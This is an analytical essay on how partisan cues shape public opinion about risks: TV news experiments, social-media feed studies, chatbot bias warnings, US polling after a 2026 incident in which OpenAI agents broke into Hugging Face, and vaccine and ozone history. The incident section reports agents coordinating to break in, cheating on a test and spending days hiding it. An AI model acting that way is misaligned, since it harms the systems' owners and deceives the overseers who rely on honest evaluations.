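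Both hosts supported Trump, so this was a division among conservatives rather than between the parties. Carlson's example is encouraging in one respect for people who want Republicans to take AI risk seriously, because he got a conservative audience to act early on a danger while blaming a country that many of them already distrusted. But he later gave airtime to a virologist who claimed that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon, so this way of raising the alarm has obvious drawbacks.

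Some viewers may watch opinion programs for entertainment and get their facts elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by having about 1,000 Fox and MSNBC viewers choose one clip to watch before guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion program over a news program. Raising the prize for a correct answer from $10 to $100 made no difference to their choices.

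Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, used Fox's channel number to measure the effect of the whole channel. ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020) explains that more than 2,000 American cable systems numbered news channels more or less haphazardly, and that people watch any channel less as its number gets higher. Suppose Fox is channel 25 in one town and 60 in another. People in the first town will tend to watch more Fox for a reason unrelated to their politics. If they also stay at home less during a lockdown, Fox is a likely cause.

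Simonov and colleagues used location data from about eight million phones and found that a 10% increase in Fox viewing reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, seemed to have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, but the results were inconclusive.

The estimate of Fox's effect shrank as the research progressed. A persuasion rate is the share of a message's previously unconvinced audience that it wins over. The first draft of *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, by Simonov and colleagues, put Fox's rate at 33.5% to 50%, while the 2021 version put it at 5.7% to 28.4%. That version also estimated that 10% more viewing reduced staying at home by 1.3 percentage points, well above the published figure. When announcing an early version, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method can't separate the effect of what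 Fox broadcast that spring from the effect of years of watching it. The comparison of Hannity and Carlson is less affected by this problem because both men's viewers had been watching Fox.

### A month of CNN

Broockman and Kalla ran the most direct test of partisan television. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they had used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN or MSNBC. They recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for pay. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch it from August 31 to September 25, 2020. Participants had to pass quizzes about the programs to get the money, and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

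The two channels covered different events. CNN reported heavily on the pandemic and Trump's handling of it, while Fox concentrated on racial protests and said little about Trump's mistakes. CNN was selective too, giving much less attention than Fox to the agreements Trump helped Israel reach with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Three days after the payments ended, the people who had watched CNN thought COVID-19 was a more important issue than the control group did. They were also more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking precautions at its rallies. They rated Trump three points lower on a feeling thermometer. They had become more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, though they didn't think any better of CNN.

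But the participants did not change their votes in the presidential election, and their attitudes toward climate change, race and policing mostly stayed the same. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and the changes that had occurred had faded (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

The result counts against the idea that committed partisans reject unwelcome news. It also suggests that partisan media have to keep repeating their version of events for it to last. But the volunteers had agreed to watch the other side's channel and had to pay attention for the quizzes, so ordinary Fox viewers might learn less. The payments increased CNN viewing and reduced Fox viewing at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed to the effect.

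### Why changing a feed did so little

Experiments on social media have mostly found much smaller effects. In the fall of 2020, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, some of whom were shown less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months, such content made up 36% of these users' feeds, compared with 54% for the control group. The researchers measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

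*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that showing users the newest posts first, instead of posts picked by an algorithm, again did not significantly change polarization over three months. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) found that leaving the platforms for six weeks before the election also had almost no effect on polarization. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), which also covers COVID-19, tracked people's use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram and found that heavier users were no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

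These findings are compatible with the television studies. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed very little political content, since political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. If it reduced like-minded political posts in the same proportion as other posts, it replaced only about one political post in every hundred items. The Fox viewers, by contrast, watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. A small change in political content can't explain the other Facebook and Instagram results, though, because people with chronological feeds saw more political content than the algorithm would have shown them, and people who left the platforms gave up all the political content they would have seen there.

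The studies also measured different things. Few Americans had a settled view of the coronavirus in February 2020, so a trusted host could make a large difference. The Facebook experiments took place during a presidential election and mostly asked about parties, candidates and ideology, which people had made up their minds about long before. Watching CNN for a month also had little effect on views of that kind.

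Another possibility is that algorithms have effects that switching them off can't undo. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because only some of the users had already been using the algorithm, the researchers could measure the effect of turning it on separately from the effect of turning it off.

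| Change in the share of users who | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to Republican issues | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected party identification or affective polarization.

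Affective polarization may respond more to hostile posts than to agreeable ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in people's X feeds, and found that this influenced their affective polarization.

None of these experiments could measure how algorithms change what people write. As *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out, ranking posts by engagement may encourage everyone to post more divisive material. A user who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts that other people wrote to rank well by engagement.

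### News coverage of the Hugging Face break-in

Early reports in two right-leaning outlets treated the July 2026 break-in as a real danger. On July 22, the Washington Examiner published *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), whose summary linked the incident to renewed regulation and new ways of testing advanced models. The next day, Fox Business published *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026), whose summary described an AI agent that "went rogue during testing." Neither outlet blamed a political party or called the fears exaggerated in its headline or summary.

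Two early reports from one side aren't enough to show whether the framing differed by party. They are also news reports, and COVID-19 coverage suggests that opinion hosts deserve at least as much attention. In February 2020, Fox's other evening programs covered the virus more than one of Carlson's and Hannity's shows and less than the other, so a researcher who looked only at those programs would have missed the largest difference on the network.

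Researchers could usefully compare news and opinion from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets over several months. Bursztyn and colleagues had five people read each program's script and judge whether it indicated that the virus was likely to cause many deaths or serious illnesses, and they counted a program that never mentioned the virus as a "no." Researchers could ask the same question about serious harm from AI and record whom each outlet blamed. Counting omissions matters because outlets could leave their audiences knowing different facts without publishing anything false. For example, left-leaning outlets might follow the lawsuits against OpenAI for months while right-leaning ones dropped the story after a week.

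### When people think a chatbot has a side

People also ask chatbots about the news, and politicians have begun to describe chatbots as partisan. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Some left-wing organizers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT because of AI executives' political donations.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party. A stronger version of the warning included a photograph of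 OpenAI's Sam Altman, which showed him with Trump if the participant was a Democrat and with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi if the participant was a Republican.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect (uncertainty range 16% to 40%). The milder warning removed 23%, which suggests the photograph added little. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The stronger warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

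People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign that these people were defending their party. But a careful person who has just learned that a source is slanted would also question it more, so the extra arguing could equally be the rational distrust described earlier.

A warning that a chatbot is biased would widen the partisan gap only if it reached one party more than the other. Suppose a chatbot's accurate account of an AI incident would raise concern by 20 points among both Democrats and Republicans. If only Republicans had heard the warning, and it reduced the chatbot's effect on them by 28%, their concern would rise by about 14 points, opening a gap of about six. Anthropic's Claude is the most likely target of such a warning, since Trump has already called Anthropic a left-wing company. Both parties have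 reason to be wary of what ChatGPT says about the seriousness of the break-in, because it is OpenAI's product and the incident involves OpenAI.

The 28% figure may not apply to questions about AI risk. The participants discussed economic claims on which experts largely agree, read the warning just before the conversation and gave their final answers right after it. They also had to use ChatGPT. Outside an experiment, a Republican who distrusts Claude can ask the chatbot from Elon Musk's company instead, and may get a different answer.

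## American opinion after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is the best test so far of whether an AI incident unites or divides Americans. OpenAI admitted what had happened, and senators in both parties took it seriously. But few voters could see any damage, because the attack took place inside companies' computers, and most of the polls that report results by party came two months later, after much else had happened.

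OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described the incident to a Senate subcommittee (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

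### Eight weeks before the president took a side

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and on July 23 Fox Business reported that the White House was monitoring the situation. The main response in Congress came in September, after OpenAI published its own investigation and several AI researchers issued public warnings.

On September 10 Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He called it "reckless" of OpenAI not to have done more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its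 models' risks. OpenAI's spokesman called the incident a warning about what more capable AI could do (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI executives were calling for the industry to slow down.

President Trump then took the opposite side. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press reported, and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 19 post in which Trump listed the campaign against AI with Russia, Ukraine and his two impeachments as hoaxes invented by Democrats. He wrote that the campaign had begun with an attack on data centers.

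Trump gave an unusually clear elite cue when he told his supporters that worrying about AI was something the other party did. He also treated a dispute over where to put buildings as part of the same plot as warnings about human extinction.

He softened his tone in November. Reuters reported early that month that he had said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation." The Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

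Americans had about eight weeks to react to the break-in before their president told them that Democrats had made up the danger. No poll from those weeks seems to have repeated an earlier question and given the results by party, though such a poll would be more useful than anything pollsters published later.

### The partisan gap depends on the question

Before the break-in, several studies found little or no partisan division over AI. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found that Democrats were only six to nine points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do more harm than good to the economy, the environment or themselves.

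Other questions already divided the parties. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point gap in the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At about the same time, YouGov found a nine-point gap in the share who worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI and its long-term effects.

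Four polls from September give results by party. Stan reports a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters that asked about data centers. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether safety or innovation should come first. YouGov asked registered voters how serious AI's risks were. Labow reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on the pace of AI development.

| View | When asked (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (D − R) |
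|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Worried that a technology will end humanity | February–March | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effects | May 9–11 | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| AI is moving too fast | May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| Oppose building data centers for AI | Published September 15 | 75% | 47% | +28 |
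| Safety should come before innovation | September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The partisan gaps after July are mostly larger, but the questions are different, and a 24-point gap on regulation existed months before the break-in became public. Despite the September gaps, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

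In the AP-NORC poll, large and similar majorities of both parties said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties also gave similar importance to protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

Agreement on human control of AI is easy to get because hardly anyone campaigns for AI that humans can't control. A Republican could call human control extremely important and still oppose every bill meant to achieve it. A question that mentions a tradeoff is a harder test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Even if Republicans were only 30% of the sample and made up the entire remaining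 14%, slightly more than half of them would have supported the standards, so this agreement must have crossed party lines.

That support existed alongside the split over China in the Politico poll. People seem more willing to accept a rule that may slow AI as a side effect than to accept falling behind another country.

### Comparing polls from before and after

Measuring the effect of the break-in would require a pollster to have asked Republicans and Democrats the same question shortly before July and again shortly afterward. No such series seems to be available. Pew Research Center's survey of June 22–28, 2026, would make an excellent baseline, but Pew published the results by age, not by party. The May blog post *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) gives Pew's figures by party, but the "June" it refers to is June 2025, more than a year before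 the break-in.

The question about pace comes closest to a match. With YouGov's May poll as the "before" and AP-NORC's as the "after," the formula gives:

Polarizing effect = (76 − 77) − (54 − 68) = +13 points

The effect is +17 when calculated with the YouGov poll from around the start of June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, which implies a margin of about six points for the gap between two parties of equal size. If the May poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change in the gap is about eight points, so the change probably wasn't due to chance alone.

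The bigger worry is that two organizations asked the question. The national share answering "too fast" was 71% in YouGov's May poll and 64% in AP-NORC's. If AP-NORC's wording or sample lowers that share by seven points in both parties, the polarizing effect is still 13 points, because the bias cancels when one party's change is subtracted from the other's. But the bias would affect the estimate of how much each party moved. In the uncorrected polls, Democrats barely changed and Republicans became 14 points less worried about the pace. Adding seven points to AP-NORC's figure for each party would mean that Democrats became six points more worried and Republicans seven points less.

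A difference between the polls would not cancel out if it affected only one party. For example, YouGov reports independents separately, while some pollsters count people who lean toward a party as members of it. In May this would have mattered little, because 69% of independents said "too fast," almost the same share as among Republicans. The wording could still affect one party's answers more than the other's. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys but not the parties within them. The answers shifted with the wording and the options offered, although more people were negative than positive in every survey.

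YouGov did repeat one question, on concern about AI ending humanity, but it published the results by ideology rather than party, and the two surveys were three years apart. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If liberals stand in for Democrats and conservatives for Republicans, the polarizing effect is +20 points, almost all of it from liberals becoming more worried.

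Some of that shift must have happened before July. In February and March, Democrats were already nine points more worried than Republicans about a technology ending humanity. In Pew's polls, Democrats' general concern rose 14 points relative to Republicans' between 2023 and 2025, about seven points a year. At that pace, the four and a half months between the May and September polls would account for less than three of the 13 points. The gap therefore probably did widen over the summer, though by how much is very uncertain.

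This kind of change doesn't show up in national figures. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%, so someone who looked only at that question could conclude that the break-in had changed nothing.

### Before and after the "hoax" remark

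There is even less to compare for the days just before and after September 14. Navigator Research's polls come closest to a series, but it published no figures for Democrats and did not give dates for its September survey. It measured net favorability the same way for AI and for industry leaders.

| Net favorability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 1–5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
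| All Americans | not reported | −9 | +1 |

Republicans became much less favorable between December and September, then regained nearly all of that in about a month. Other people also became more favorable between September and October, by about six points if Republicans were about 40% of the sample, and few of them take their cues from Trump. Alarm over the summer's news may have faded among Americans generally. That could explain about six points of the Republican recovery and leave about ten for something specific to Republicans, such as reassurance from Trump.

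Those ten points may be sampling error. With about 400 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on a change in their net favorability would be about 13 points, so even the full 16-point rebound only slightly exceeds it. Favorability also doesn't measure whether people think AI is safe. A Republican who finds a chatbot useful may still want the government to inspect it.

*Trump and AI* surveyed people on September 15–16, right after the first remark, and its results suggest that Republicans had not yet followed the president. While 77% of them approved of his performance overall, only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28% thought that Trump did. Many Republicans therefore disagreed with his apparent priorities on AI but still approved of him overall. They may not have heard his remark, or they may not have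 cared much about the issue.

Many people do miss what Trump says about AI. After he signed an order officially renaming it "Super Intelligence," 59% of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about this. (If Republicans adopt the name and Democrats refuse to, pollsters will have a new wording problem.)

### What could have widened the gap

The break-in alone poorly explains a drop in Republican concern. It gave Republicans no reason to think AI was safer, and a Republican senator led the best-known investigation. It could have raised concern more among Democrats, who already distrusted the administration and had more reason to doubt that anyone was in control.

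The break-in could also have widened the gap indirectly, by drawing attention to AI. Before July, many voters believed in the danger without giving it much thought. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). By October, 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI, according to Navigator Research. In Zaller's model, greater attention unites people when leaders agree and divides them when leaders disagree. Senators in both parties were criticizing OpenAI when attention rose in early September, but a few days later Trump gave his supporters a reason to dismiss the subject.

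Trump's remarks are a plausible cause of the partisan gap on AI risk, since the two polls that found the largest gaps, YouGov's and AP-NORC's, both came after them. But there are no comparable polls from the week before. The remarks also can't explain why liberals became so much more worried than in 2023, unless liberals were reacting against Trump. Research on Democratic cues and climate skepticism suggests this is possible, but only a small part of those three years came after September 14.

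Disputes over data centers could have made AI partisan without changing anyone's view of whether it might escape human control. The 28-point partisan gap on building them is the largest in the table. The parties were also divided over technology's effect on the environment well before the break-in. In YouGov's February and March survey, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about it, a gap four times as large as the one on human extinction. Respondents who say AI's risks are "very serious," or that it is developing too fast, may be thinking about electricity bills and water use.

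Yet many Republicans also oppose data centers, which doesn't fit Trump's description of a Democratic hoax well. Stan notes that 47% of Republicans opposed them in the New York Times/Siena poll. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave. In October an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers, and even more opposed having one in their own community, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because nearly half of Americans already opposed new data centers in their area in the Annenberg survey from early in the year, when the partisan gap on the pace of AI was probably still small.

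Researchers could test the data center explanation by asking half of a sample about data centers before AI's dangers, and the other half in the reverse order. If the partisan gap on danger were larger when data centers came first, that would suggest people were mixing up the two subjects.

The midterm campaign is the hardest cause to separate from the rest. Campaigns remind people of their party loyalties, and Democratic politicians were talking about technology far more than they had at the start of the year. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, which gave Democrats a reason to continue. As the election approached, Republicans who were worried about AI might have become reluctant to agree with the Democrats' criticism.

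Polls taken after the election should help a little. If the campaign caused most of the gap, the gap should shrink once voters stop thinking about candidates. But Trump's friendlier remark about guardrails came in early November too, so a smaller gap could also mean that Republicans were following him. A gap as large as September's would be more informative, because it would suggest that the division no longer depended on the campaign or on the president calling the danger a hoax.

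On present evidence, Trump's remarks and the campaign probably did more than the break-in itself to divide the parties, and the issue of data centers probably makes the division look larger than it is on safety alone. This judgment rests on timing and plausibility, since the polls don't show how many points of the gap are due to each cause.

### The Senate hearing on "rogue AI"

Senators did not divide neatly by party at a September 30 hearing on the break-in. Hawley, who chaired it, said of developers whose systems cause damage, "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing negligence and product-liability law might already apply, but he told the news site Tech Policy Press that he expected a lot of confusing case law and would prefer a clearer statute. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if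 nobody can prove it was careless, for cases where AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Liu reports no objection from senators of either party. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

Slowing down was more contentious, and Democratic senators disagreed with each other about it. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, had much the same worry and described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, challenged them. He doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

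Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the senators that recent incidents "are our warning shots." The president had called the danger a Democratic hoax eleven days earlier, but none of the senators Liu quotes called it imaginary. However, Hawley ran the hearing and was among the Republicans most critical of AI companies long before July, so his position is weak evidence of how most Republican senators would vote.

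Liability also has support outside Congress. The day before the hearing, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." California filed its own lawsuit in November, so a Republican senator and a state run by Democrats were both trying to hold OpenAI responsible. This bipartisan pressure could change if the Trump administration, which has fought state AI laws, sided with OpenAI against California.

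Agreement that a company should pay for damage has not yet overcome Congress's usual difficulty in regulating technology. In September, ABC News reported that lawmakers in both parties wanted more guardrails on technology, but that even narrow attempts to regulate the industry had failed over the years.

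## Technological risks that did not divide the parties

COVID-19 and climate change divided Democrats and Republicans, but many other dangers never did. Most of these are poor comparisons. A faulty airbag, for example, differs from climate change in so many ways that we can't tell which difference kept it from dividing the parties. Comparing two vaccines with each other comes closer to a fair test.

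### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. Federal health officials recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991 and an HPV vaccine for all girls aged 11 or 12 in 2006. By 2000, 47 states required the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren, and few parents had objected. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) reports that dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine after 2006, but all except one rejected the idea.

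Kahan is the legal scholar who developed the theory of identity-protective cognition. He and Landrum argue that unease about sex can't fully explain the uproar over the HPV vaccine, since it should also have caused one over the vaccine for hepatitis B, which is sexually transmitted too. They blame decisions by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil.

Merck first asked the Food and Drug Administration to fast-track its review of the HPV vaccine, an option only for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the agency at first approved the vaccine for females only. A shot just for girls against a sexually transmitted virus was new, and it led to headlines about a "promiscuity" vaccine. Kahan and Landrum think an ordinary review would have led to approval for both sexes within three years.

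Merck then went to state legislatures. States usually let public health boards decide which vaccines to require, and these boards follow federal recommendations and attract little attention. Merck instead paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing abortion restrictions, to lobby for quick mandates. Groups on the religious right had promised not to fight the vaccine's approval if it stayed voluntary. But Merck had a commercial reason to hurry, because GlaxoSmithKline was about to release a rival vaccine.

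Merck also gave money to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, whom religious conservatives admired. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine. After journalists reported the contributions, the legislature overturned his order before anyone had received a shot under it, and Merck stopped lobbying. Conservatives rejected Perry's strong cue in favor of the vaccine, perhaps because they had learned about Merck's contributions. This fits poorly with the idea that people follow their own party's leaders.

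*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) says that parents heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from pediatricians they had chosen, but about the HPV vaccine from news reports of a political fight. It notes that about 90% of children had the hepatitis B vaccine while legislatures were arguing over HPV. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. These figures exaggerate the difference in parents' attitudes, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine and hardly any required the HPV vaccine.

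An experiment gives more direct evidence that visible conflict matters. In *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues showed people arguments about the vaccine from fictional experts with different cultural values. Groups with opposing values moved further apart when each heard the argument it favored from an expert who shared its values and the opposing argument from one who didn't. When the experts switched sides, the division disappeared. But the experiment compared cultural groups rather than parties, and it didn't test the effect of having a legislature rather than a health board make the decision.

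### Doubts about the vaccine comparison

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines had less similar histories than Kahan and Landrum suggest. Kahan and Landrum date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but the Food and Drug Administration first approved one in 1981. Doctors had used it for ten years before officials recommended it for every infant, while Merck sought mandates for the HPV vaccine within months of its approval. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reported that even some public health groups that favored HPV vaccination were uneasy about the rush to require it.

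Politicians were also involved in hepatitis B vaccination, and some legislatures helped pass the mandates. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, made childhood vaccination one of the first causes of his presidency in 1993, and drug companies fought his plan for the government to buy every child's vaccines. Neither his support nor that fight turned Republican parents against vaccines.

Offering a vaccine only to girls doesn't have to cause a dispute, either. Britain began offering the HPV vaccine to girls alone in 2008, through schools and without a mandate, and more than 80% soon took it. This makes Merck's campaign for mandates a more likely cause of the American dispute than the decision to start with girls. Rhode Island's experience also fits this explanation. Its health department added HPV to the list of vaccines required for school in 2015, and some parents protested, but no national dispute followed.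 Even so, only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia now require the vaccine for school, according to *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States*.

Hepatitis B vaccination was also more controversial than the phrase "no controversy" suggests. In February 1999 Eagle Forum (1999), a conservative group, attacked compulsory vaccination, citing hepatitis B as one example. That spring John Mica, a Republican subcommittee chairman, convened the first federal hearing on vaccine safety in over ten years, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critics Question Safety of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999). In July a physicians' group called for a moratorium. But 41 states already required the vaccine by then (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Doctors Call for Moratorium on Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 1999), so the critics were trying to undo a settled policy.

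Democrats and Republicans long agreed about childhood vaccination. *Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States* cites a 2009 Pew survey in which 71% of each party thought childhood vaccinations should be mandatory. Then COVID-19 made vaccines partisan. *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023) describes the worry that hostility to COVID-19 vaccines would spread to other vaccines. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025), 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said in late 2025 that they would be likely to recommend the hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn in their household.

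In December 2025, federal advisers chosen by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative (KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025)). A court blocked the change in March 2026. The share of babies vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026, according to *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026). *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) points out that the advisers can't have started this decline, because it began in mid-2023. The vaccine's quiet introduction seems to have kept it out of party conflict for about 25 years, until a bigger conflict over a different vaccine spread to it.

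### How the ozone layer stayed bipartisan

The ozone layer is a harder case to explain than hepatitis B, because the danger was famous, the science was incomplete and a large industry had something to lose. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting upward and releasing chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

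Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged at the end, so a single atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the theory that they depleted the ozone layer. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by doing so. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. This was easy because other propellants were cheap. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules look unlikely.

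In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted the loss or could yet prove its cause. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs.

Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. The company had reason to expect American rules whatever it did, and an international treaty would bind its European competitors too. It could also hope to sell more profitable replacements. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up, whereas a coal company could not afford to give up coal. But DuPont did not have replacements ready. It said they would take about five years to develop and would be worth the investment only if regulation created a market. By helping to create that market, the treaty helped make CFCs cheaper to replace.

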